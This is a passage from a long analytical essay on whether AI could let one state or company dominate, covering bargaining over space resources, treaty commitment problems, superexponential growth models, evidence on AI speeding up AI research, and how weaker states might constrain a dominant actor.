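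Moorhouse also shows that the two sides should expect the gain to shrink if they wait, even if they don't know whose odds will improve. Suppose the leader's chance is now 80% and is equally likely to move to 70% or 90%. A move to 70% would add about 940 units to the gain, but a move to 90% would remove about 2,390. The trailing side has more reason to sign early, because the leader's bargaining position tends to improve with time. But since waiting shrinks the expected gain, the trailing side can raise the leader's share to a level where both do better by signing now than by waiting.

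MacAskill and Moorhouse made a similar point a year earlier with different odds. They thought both the United States and China would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources above a 20% chance of having everything. On the logarithmic measure, a 20% chance of 10,000 units is worth about 6 guaranteed units, while a fifth of the total is 2,000. They also suggested that a country well ahead could promise to share with the others, which would let it keep its lead by agreement and give it time to move carefully. They argued that an 80% share is much better than an 80% chance of the whole and a 20% chance of nothing.

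All these gains depend on how much each power fears losing. If a government valued its ten-thousandth unit as much as its first, an even chance of 10,000 or 1 would be worth 5,000.5 units to it, and it would have no reason to accept a guaranteed 5,000. A state that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich probably resembles the logarithmic case, but a government with a plan for every star might not.

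The figures also assume that both sides will keep the deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once superintelligence exists, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share. Both powers would want a binding treaty while their chances of winning are between 8% and 92%. By the time the winner has to honour the treaty, its chance is 100%, which is outside that range.

An unreliable treaty could still be worth signing. Suppose each government has an even chance of winning and thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner, whichever side it is, will honour the equal split. The treaty is then worth about 707 guaranteed units to each, far below 5,000 but seven times the value of no treaty. Moorhouse similarly argues that both parties can accept some risk that an attractive deal fails. But this reasoning depends on the treaty having little downside before the race ends. A government that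 slowed its own AI programme in return for the promise could lower its chance of winning, and might then lose more than the promise was worth.

### What might hold the deal together

Sanctions and a bad reputation would not be enough to hold the winner to its agreements. Moorhouse writes that if a great power can win a decisive strategic advantage by reneging, "those threats don't matter". They can also fail against a state that is far from dominant. *Law-Following AI 3*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of Ukraine, which surrendered the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances that Russia later violated. The post suggests that other countries facing Russia might reasonably doubt such agreements. Russia broke its word even though it was still exposed to sanctions, and a dominant actor would not have that exposure.

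Moorhouse proposes four remedies. The two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. This requires that each can see the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about later cooperation. They could agree only on resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years and negotiate again near the end of that period, but this protects the weaker side only if power is still fairly balanced then. Each could bind itself by giving AI systems the authority to punish violations, including its own government's, provided that the other side can verify what those systems will do. Or they could build a joint military force under AI control to enforce the treaty. That would work only if neither can capture the force, tamper with the AI, or later become strong enough to defeat it.

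Growing in step has a precedent in nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union and the United States checked each other's arsenals with satellites and inspections, and their 1972 treaty on missile defences kept both vulnerable to attack. But Moorhouse notes that a country might develop the technology for a breakaway in secret. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but would each like to shoot the other in the back. Future dealings cannot restrain them, because the one who is shot has no chance to retaliate. If an AI breakthrough could also leave the other side unable to retaliate, the powers would have to detect it beforehand.

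A balance of this kind might also become too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that bearing the cost indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate commitment problem, in which a state attacks because it expects one war to cost less than arming forever. Two powers spreading through the solar system would have to keep matching each other for far longer than the Cold War lasted.

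Binding AI systems is the most novel of these ideas, and it addresses the cause of the problem. In Fearon's model, the declining state would be safe if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in. A machine certain to retaliate could provide that commitment, as long as the declining state still had the means to retaliate. A machine could also provide a guarantee that neither side's word can, if it were certain to restrain the rising state.

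*Law-Following AI 3* considers a smaller version of this problem, in which two AI companies agree to share their profits. One company fears that the other's AI will secretly send money to the other's shareholders, or corrupt the courts so that nobody can enforce the contract. The paper proposes that both companies use only AI systems that obey the law and treat the contract as binding, and let a neutral inspector confirm this. That proposal relies on a state above the companies to make the law. A dominant government could rewrite the law its AI obeyed, so its AI would need a restraint that the government could not remove.

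Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of these mechanisms would work, but is "more hopeful than not". That hope depends on building them early, because once one side has a decisive advantage, the other can no longer insist on an inspection or contribute much to a joint army, and the winner has no reason to agree to either. But while the outcome is still uncertain enough to make the deal attractive, leaders will have little experience with the machines that would have to enforce it, and may find them too strange to trust.

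### Arming for better terms

Even if the two powers could bind themselves, they would still have to agree on the shares. At even odds, by Moorhouse's arithmetic, any split from 1% to 99% leaves both better off, so almost the whole range is open to bargaining. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2026) models how governments might prepare for such a negotiation. The model is meant to explain why governments subsidise technology that private firms could use against their rivals in space, even though international law makes the governments liable for the damage.

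The model has two countries with one space firm each. First, each government announces a subsidy for building "gunships", which stand for any means of taking resources from a competitor. The governments then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources of space. Each knows what would happen if the talks failed: the firms would build their fleets and fight, and each firm's chance of winning would equal its share of all the gunships. The first country's share under the treaty, φ, is

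φ = g₁/(g₁ + g₂) + [αm₂ − (1 − α)m₁]/c

Here g₁ and g₂ are the fleets that the two firms would build without a treaty, m₁ and m₂ are their costs before subsidies, and c is the total value of the resources. The first country's bargaining strength is α, between 0 and 1. That country receives the share it could expect to win by fighting, adjusted so that it also gets a fraction α of the money both sides save by not building.

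A government can therefore improve its terms by enlarging its threatened fleet. Davies and colleagues prove that the outcome in which neither government offers a subsidy is unstable. If the country with cheaper production bargains at least as well as the other, each government subsidises a fraction of the cost equal to its own bargaining strength. Suppose the two bargain equally well, costs rise with the square of fleet size, and one country can build at a quarter of the other's cost. The country with cheaper production would then threaten to build twice as many gunships as the other, and the treaty would give it two-thirds of the resources. In the model, the governments never pay these subsidies, because the treaty keeps the firms from building the fleets.

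Davies and colleagues conclude that "current might makes future right" and expect today's leading space powers to dictate how space resources are divided. They compare this to the age of the East India Company, which at one point had more than 260,000 soldiers. European states often licensed private ships to seize their rivals' cargo, and banned the practice only in 1856, after it had begun to do them more harm than good.

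The model is simplified to two countries, with no uncertainty about which is stronger. It also assumes that both sides will obey the treaty after signing, which Fearon and Powell doubt. Real governments pay for technology before they negotiate, and they keep it after they sign. A country that had used its cheaper production to win two-thirds of the resources could still outbuild its rival. If its advantage grew, it could again threaten to do so unless it received a larger share.

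## Could AI make one actor powerful enough to ignore everyone else?

AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage through military or economic means. It could provide a weapon or defence that rivals cannot counter, such as a way to find and destroy all their nuclear missiles before launch. A state could gain this military advantage quickly and in secret, even with a fairly ordinary economy. Alternatively, AI could make a state's economy grow until everyone else's output is trivial by comparison.

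Tom Davidson explores the economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative and tentative. A country could take this route without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It could keep every treaty it had signed, including one on space, until nobody could do anything about a breach. Moorhouse proposes that rivals retaliate early against small violations, but this would not stop a country that committed none.

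A large economy does not by itself let one actor dominate the others. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia because Russia has nuclear weapons. An economic leader would still have to turn its wealth into technology that could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. Davidson considers only whether the economics could work and leaves military questions aside.

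### How a lead in output could widen

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so if American output is eight times Britain's today, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

AGI might change this by letting a country turn output into labour. At present a rich country can build more machines, but it cannot manufacture the people who run them. If computers and robots could do every job, a country could use part of each year's output to make more of them, and they would produce more output, some of which would go into making still more workers. This loop alone would produce fast growth at a steady rate. But some of the new workers would do research, and better technology would let all of them produce more, so the growth rate would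 rise. Davidson calls this superexponential growth.

Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's and both grow at 3% a year. The rival needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind, but the ratio between their sizes increases as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the rival's. If growth levelled off at one doubling every ten years, the same delay would make the leader only about 2.6 times as large. The argument therefore depends on growth becoming extremely fast. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

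To draw the paths of separate economies, Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate.

Take a leader that produces 60 units and a follower that produces 40, with no trade or copying between them. When kt = 0.0125, the leader's output is 60/(1 − 0.75) = 240 and the follower's is 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80. The leader's share of the total has risen from 60% to 75%. When kt = 0.016, the leader produces 1,500 and the follower about 111, so the leader's share is about 93%. If the leader's growth starts at 3% a year, k is 0.0005 and the timetable is as follows:

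| Years from the start | kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 16.7 | 0.0083 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 25 | 0.0125 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 32 | 0.0160 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 33.2 | 0.0166 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The leader gains little for a generation and then nearly everything within a few years. Its share rises by less than half a percentage point a year for the first 17 years, so other countries might not see the danger in time. Soon after the last row, the equation gives infinite output, which no real economy can reach, so it is useful only for describing what happens before growth meets some physical limit.

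### Why trade raises the bar

In the equation, an economy's growth depends only on its own size. Small countries today often grow at least as fast as large ones because they can buy machines and ideas from everyone else. When countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc.

This is a serious problem for a leader of ordinary size. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while the rest of the world formed a single bloc, then under the equation its share would fall to about 3% by the time kt reached 0.0125. It also could not easily bargain for a larger share, because the others would know that it would do worse without them. After a century of trade, it still does not produce most of the world's output.

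The threshold is therefore half of world output. A country above it could refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else combined, or threaten to refuse unless it got terms that kept it ahead. The threshold would be lower if the other countries did not trade freely with one another. For example, a leader with 40% would be larger than any rival if the remaining 60% were split into three blocs of 20%.

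Davidson suggests that the United States could cross the threshold by repeating Britain's rise. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now about 1 to 3. If that ratio grew eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce just over 70% of world output. The same calculation would take China from about 20% to two-thirds.

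The comparison shows that relative growth on this scale has happened before, but it is weak evidence that a country can reach 70%. Britain's rise took four centuries, and more than nine-tenths of world output was still produced elsewhere. If the American economy grew at 13% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, an eightfold relative gain would take about 22 years. The United States would have to sustain this extraordinarily high growth throughout, without its trading partners sharing much of it.

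A bloc of countries would start much closer to dominance. Davidson calculates that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce slightly more than half of world output. That majority is so thin that the bloc would lose it if Australia left. The bloc would also have to keep the European Union's 27 governments in agreement about whom to exclude.

### What it would cost to stop trading

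No country makes everything a modern economy needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and an American government that cut itself off from other countries would have to work out how to build them itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third of its former level.

If everyone lost the same proportion of their output, the leader's share would not change. A 60–40 split would become 20 to 13.3, which still gives the leader 60%. But the countries that kept ASML and Taiwan's chip factories might lose less than the United States. Starting from 60–40, the leader would lose its majority if its output shrank by more than 1.5 times the factor by which the others' output shrank. Starting from 8 to 3, it would keep its majority until that ratio reached about 2.7.

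A government might accept a temporary loss of this size for the sake of lasting dominance. An economy that had fallen to a third of its size would recover in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. These figures assume that the loss would not slow growth, but in Davidson's equation a smaller economy grows more slowly. If output stayed at a third of its earlier level, with k unchanged, the leader would need three times as long to reach any given share.

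The leader might avoid most of the cost of lost trade by withdrawing gradually, so that its output kept rising. It might also negotiate a trade deal that left it ahead, since its partners would do even worse if it withdrew. Davidson finds gradual withdrawal especially plausible and does not think the cost defeats the argument. The larger doubt in the Forethought essay is whether the leader could stop technological diffusion, the spread of its technology to others.

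Members of a bloc would also have to worry that it would later split. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the members together, or that they might use AI to make a binding promise not to split again. The second reply assumes that the members can solve the commitment problem, which is the same problem that prevents an equal division of space. If they can, the United States and China might be able to as well. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

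### Could a company do it?

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else, and judges this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but own few of the factories, vehicles and power stations that labour would need to produce anything physical.

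The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, roughly four times annual output. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up in AI, it would need capital that could copy itself once a month to match that total, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that speed, the company would own only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

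In a later note, Davidson wrote that the calculation should start from the more capable AI that would follow a software intelligence explosion, which makes monthly doubling easier to believe. A government would still have strong reasons to step in, since industrial power on that scale could become military power. The company would have to hold off regulators, courts and the army while it built an economy larger than the rest of the world's.

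### Is the research loop already running?

Davidson's economic loop has not started, because robots do not yet build most of the economy's factories and robots. A narrower loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, has had measurable effects. The best public evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

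METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many tests of ability, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The gap may exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make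 the later improvement look too large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress would mean a much larger increase in what researchers get done. AI models improve through better software and more computing power (compute) for training. If AI speeds up only the software, software must advance two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better software requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the work must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up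 the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain in researchers' output at about 12 times.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. A change that fast would fit Powell's condition for a failed bargain, since power might shift enormously before the two sides could renegotiate. But the extrapolation assumes that each gain will make the next at least as easy to achieve, and nobody has yet observed that for long.

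Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the gain comes from AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and the extra compute also speeds up progress. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast would then require about 5.3 times as much labour if compute stayed the same, but only 2.5 times as much if compute also rose 2.5-fold. After allowing for the additional compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If this is right, a lead would depend more on chips, and a laboratory with a capable model but few chips would find it harder to get far ahead of its rivals.

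Google DeepMind has given a less consistent account of how much AI speeds up its work. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if AI help had kept progress at its usual rate while ideas became harder to find, though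 the October report has the advantage of being based on measurements.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead over China is much larger in chips than in models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the leading American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. Parrack, in the *ForeWord* episode on Starship, estimates about nine times as much. A lead of only months, despite that much more compute, suggests that extra compute is a rather inefficient way to gain time.

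Satellite images provide a check on part of this comparison. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there.

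The result was computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the data entry for the site, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. These two sites alone can't show how the two countries compare, because either country might spread its chips over more places.

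*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030, largely because American export controls limit its access to manufacturing technology. The gap between the compute that the United States and China each have is smaller, probably in part because China also uses imported chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

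The lead therefore depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power supply could also help it narrow the gap. Electricity would matter most if American companies had chips they lacked the power to run, but at present China's more pressing shortage is of chips.

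### Why growth might not explode

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges. One reason is that growth may depend less on what people do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve, as Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If a new drug takes five years of laboratory work and five years of clinical trials, AI that finished the laboratory work instantly would only halve the total time.

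This objection applies to Davidson's equation. If bottlenecks kept growth exponential, a 60–40 split would stay 60–40 even if both economies grew at 30% a year. The leader gains share only if growth keeps accelerating. The objection is weaker if AI can also do the slow tasks, for instance by predicting a drug's effects well enough to shorten the trials. The record of past growth cannot settle this, because no past technology could replace human labour in general. METR's findings do not settle it either, because they concern software research on tasks with clear answers, and a company can copy a program much faster than it can build a power station.

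Other sceptics accept that AI will eventually automate the economy but expect it to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. On that timetable, governments would have over a decade to respond to a rival's growing lead, although Davidson's table shows that such a lead may not look alarming at first.

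If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for a year while Chinese laboratories stayed at the old one, a lead of six to nine months would grow to 18 to 21 months of progress at the Chinese rate. The lead would grow less if Chinese laboratories also used AI to speed up their research, as they have every reason to do. The evidence suggests that a few American companies are extending their lead, and that the United States is too if its government can use what they build, but that lead is not yet decisive. The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, half the share that Davidson's economic route requires, and has not shown that AI can disarm Russia or China.

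## What could weaker states still do to a dominant actor?

Weaker states can ally against a stronger one, threaten it with nuclear retaliation, sabotage its weapons projects, cut off its trade or refuse to accept its leadership. By the stricter definition, a lead in AI would be decisive only if it let the leading actor overcome all of these constraints, and some would be much harder to overcome than others.

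The nearest historical test is the period after 1991, when the Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival of similar strength. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority and so reach an "eternal 1991".

### Would the others unite?

According to balance-of-power theory, states that face an overwhelming power will build up their own forces or form alliances against it. Coalitions defeated Napoleon, and later Germany in two world wars. Waltz expected other states to balance against the United States too. He thought a world with a single great power was the least durable arrangement, partly because such a power takes on too many tasks abroad, and partly because even a restrained one makes others worry about its future conduct. But he admitted that his theory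 could not predict how long a new balance would take to form.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, replied that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. The United States was too far ahead for any one state to match, and an alliance uses its members' resources less efficiently than a single state uses its own. Geography also favoured the Americans. Past coalitions formed against continental powers, such as France and Germany, whose armies directly threatened their neighbours. The United States has an ocean on either side, and any state in Europe or Asia that armed to match it would first alarm its own neighbours. Wohlforth thought the main danger to this arrangement was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

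For the next two decades no coalition formed against the United States. Simms (2011), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on American primacy, recalls that NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 led to talk of an alliance between Russia and China, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 to talk of a European one led by France and Germany. Neither produced a formal alliance. Simms adds that the European Union, China and other powers together had easily enough economic strength to balance the United States, so a lack of means cannot fully explain why they didn't. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, suggests that they also lacked a motive, because none of them feared that growing American power would end its existence as a sovereign state.

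States facing an actor made dominant by AI might well have that fear, which would give them a much stronger reason to unite than anyone had in 2003. But they would have far fewer resources to combine. On Davidson's figures, a leader with 93% of world output would face a coalition with at most 7%. To succeed, the coalition would have to form while it could still beat the leader, when the leader's advantage might be growing too slowly to frighten anyone.

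### Resistance without an alliance

Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that other major powers had already begun to use international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American plans without directly challenging American military strength. Pape warned that this "soft balancing" could prepare the way for military balancing if the United States kept fighting preventive wars unilaterally.

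The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-known case. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, and the Security Council did not pass the resolution the United States wanted. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish soil. The invasion still began less than three weeks after that vote, and Baghdad fell in April.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, did not accept that such resistance was balancing at all. By their standard, a state balances only if it does something it would not have done had the United States been less powerful. Governments also obstruct the United States to make money, to deal with threats in their own region, to win elections, or because they think a policy is wrong. Brooks and Wohlforth compared these explanations with soft balancing in the four cases its supporters cited most:

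- Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme;
- Russia's partnerships with China and India;
- military cooperation within the European Union;
- opposition to the Iraq war.

They found no evidence that fear of American power had influenced any of them. They also pointed out that allies had defied Washington during the Cold War, though those allies plainly were not trying to bring it down. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the postwar monetary system, and the major European allies refused to help the United States in Vietnam.

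Pape's side counts acts that obstruct the United States as balancing, while Brooks and Wohlforth count only those that American power caused. The second, stricter standard is right for testing balance-of-power theory. But a weaker state that wants its half of the asteroids needs resistance to work, whatever the motive. The Iraq war is discouraging by either standard, because opposition made the war harder but did not prevent it.

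Brooks and Wohlforth extended their argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008). As the Rising Powers Initiative summarises it, the usual constraints in international relations theory are "generally inapplicable" to a state as dominant as the United States then was. According to *Book review* (2015), the book's central claim is that past a certain concentration of power, outside constraints on the leading state's security policy largely stop working. Brooks and Wohlforth still favoured American restraint, but they thought the case for it had to rest on the country's own long-term interest, because other powers would not compel it.

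Erik Voeten, in the same symposium, accepts most of this but thinks the lack of a rival also left other states freer to oppose the United States. In 1983 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported the deployment of American missiles although most Germans wanted to postpone it. In 2002 his successor, Gerhard Schröder, stepped up his opposition to the Iraq war for electoral reasons. Voeten suggests that a chancellor who still had to fear the Soviet army might have been more cooperative, though he does not think Schröder was trying to balance American power.

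If that is right, the United States lost some of its followers' loyalty because it was dominant. A dominant actor would mind such a loss less if it no longer needed followers.

### Retaliation

A dominant actor would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Russia's arsenal protected it after 1991 without any coalition, and even a few surviving missiles can deter a stronger state. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

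That sets a very high standard for any defence. If a rival has 600 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept 99.5% of them, three would still reach their targets on average. For a 95% chance of stopping all 600, each warhead's chance of getting through would have to be no more than about 1 in 11,700.

This calculation treats the chance of stopping each warhead as independent of the others. AI might do better by defeating the whole arsenal at once, for instance by tracking every missile submarine or by disabling the network that carries the order to fire. But such a method could also fail all at once, and the leader could not test it on the real arsenal without starting the war. So even a leader able to disarm its rivals might not be confident enough to try.

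Space-based interceptors in low orbit could hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while their engines were still burning. Because the interceptors keep moving, only a small fraction are close enough to any launch site at a given moment, so the defender needs a great many. Cheap launch would make such a fleet more affordable. In the Forethought episode on Starship, Parrack and Davidson discuss how rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A rival could also use low-flying cruise missiles or bombs hidden in ships, neither of which passes through space.

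In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems", weapons that an enemy could not reliably destroy in a first strike, so that neither would have a reason to attack first. A country worried about a rival's AI could likewise build more missiles, hide them better, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. That last step would also make accidental war more likely.

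Retaliation is probably the hardest of the outside constraints for AI to remove, but it may do little to enforce a treaty about space. A country can believably threaten to destroy American cities if the United States is about to conquer it, but the threat is much less believable if the United States has taken 60% of the asteroid belt after promising to stop at 50%, because carrying it out would bring about the threatening country's own destruction. A leading country that took a little more each year might never give its rival a cause worth a nuclear war. It could end up with nearly everything beyond Earth, even though it could not dominate Earth itself while the rival kept its missiles.

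### Attacking the project first

If retaliation might not work after a rival has built a decisive AI system, there is a case for attacking before the system is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence based on this threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to disable the project, first by hacking and covert sabotage and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres.

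Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat mainly as a reason not to race. They think a nuclear-armed rival might gamble that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories would not escalate, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. In their view, an American project could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would do, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. They think a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to keep secret.

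Forethought's essay on early agreements suggests that two powers agreeing to share resources might also agree to leave each other a way to disable their capabilities, on the model of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A country would then need a much larger lead before it could gain by breaking the agreement.

Critics of AI deterrence doubt that rivals would know when to strike. An AI project close to a decisive breakthrough might look much like one building the next commercial model, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise. The developer could also spread its work over many sites and keep copies of the model elsewhere, so an attack might delay the project by only a few months. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Deterrence also fails if the developer's government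 expects that its rivals will not go to war over a data centre.

The speed of progress makes the timing harder still. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improves a country's military gradually, other states can keep up by developing their own systems, or step in before the advantage becomes decisive. A sudden leap is more likely to produce a dominant actor but leaves rivals very little time to notice and react. The threat of sabotage therefore works best when progress is slow, though rivals need it least then because they have time to catch up.

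### Cutting off trade

An embargo can hurt a strong country that depends on something only others make. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in electric motors and many weapons. The United States lowered some of its tariffs in the truce that followed. An AI leader might similarly depend on Dutch chip-making machines or Taiwanese chip factories.

How much an embargo hurts the leader depends on how long it needs to replace the goods it can no longer import. Suppose the embargo reduces the leader's output by a tenth until it can make those goods itself. If that takes ten years, the leader loses a full year's output. If AI cuts the time to six months, it loses about 18 days' output, which a government might readily accept in exchange for half the solar system. AI would therefore weaken the threat of an embargo even if the leader had no military advantage.

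The countries imposing the embargo would also have to stay united. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, observes that after the Cold War a failure to agree hurt the United States less than it hurt others, which let Washington bargain with them one at a time. Singapore, for example, backed the American war on terrorism and got a free trade agreement. An AI leader could offer cheap medicines, robots or AI services to any country that left the embargo, and each government would know that its neighbours had the same offer.

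A dominant actor could seize a factory whose owners refused to supply it. But the factory might be of little use without its engineers, who could refuse to work or destroy the equipment. Until AI could do their jobs, force would be a poor substitute for trade. Industry in space would eventually end this dependence, because a lunar plant that made its own parts from lunar rock would need nothing that a country on Earth could withhold.

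### Refusing to follow

Weaker states can also withhold legitimacy, meaning their acceptance that a leader has a right to lead. Strong states have sometimes given up part of their freedom of action to gain that acceptance, so they must have valued it.

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what states do with the sudden power they gain by winning a great war. The winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to build a lasting order that the others accept. Ikenberry argues that Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1919 and 1945 increasingly chose to build an order, through institutions that also put some limits on their own power. Such institutions "limit the returns to power", so that a state with a temporary advantage cannot use it to take everything permanently. The losers then risk less by accepting the winner's lead. An equal division of space would be an extreme limit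 of this kind.

A winner has two main reasons to accept such limits. Its power will probably decline, and rules made while it is strong may protect it later. Leading willing followers also takes less effort than coercing states or bargaining with each one separately. Ikenberry notes that in Iraq the United States could not call on NATO's treaty obligations and had to persuade governments one by one to send troops and keep them there.

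The first reason works like insurance. Suppose the leader loses 10 units by following the rules while it is ahead, but would gain 50 from them if it fell behind. The rules are worth having if its chance of falling behind is above 20%. If its lead is permanent, that chance is zero and it gives up the 10 units for nothing. Ikenberry accepts this logic, writing that the United States would have an incentive to reduce its commitments only if its officials thought its dominance would "last forever". In 2005 that belief would have been foolish, but it might be reasonable for an actor with a decisive advantage in AI.

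Realists could object to this reason even where the lead is temporary, because the rules protect a declining leader only if the states that overtake it keep obeying them. Realists expect those states to write new rules. Ikenberry replies that institutions, particularly those among democracies, become harder to replace as countries organize more of their affairs around them.

The second reason would hold even if the lead were permanent, because ruling with other people's consent would still save the leader money and trouble every year. But followers were valuable because they supplied soldiers, bases, factories and local officials. If AI systems and robots could do all this work, unwilling followers would cause the leader little more expense or trouble than willing ones. The second reason would then disappear, even if the lead were only temporary.

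A dominant actor would need other people's cooperation least in space. An empire on Earth has to govern the people it conquers, and they can strike, hide food or fight. Nobody lives on the asteroids, so a country that took them would have no one there to persuade or suppress.

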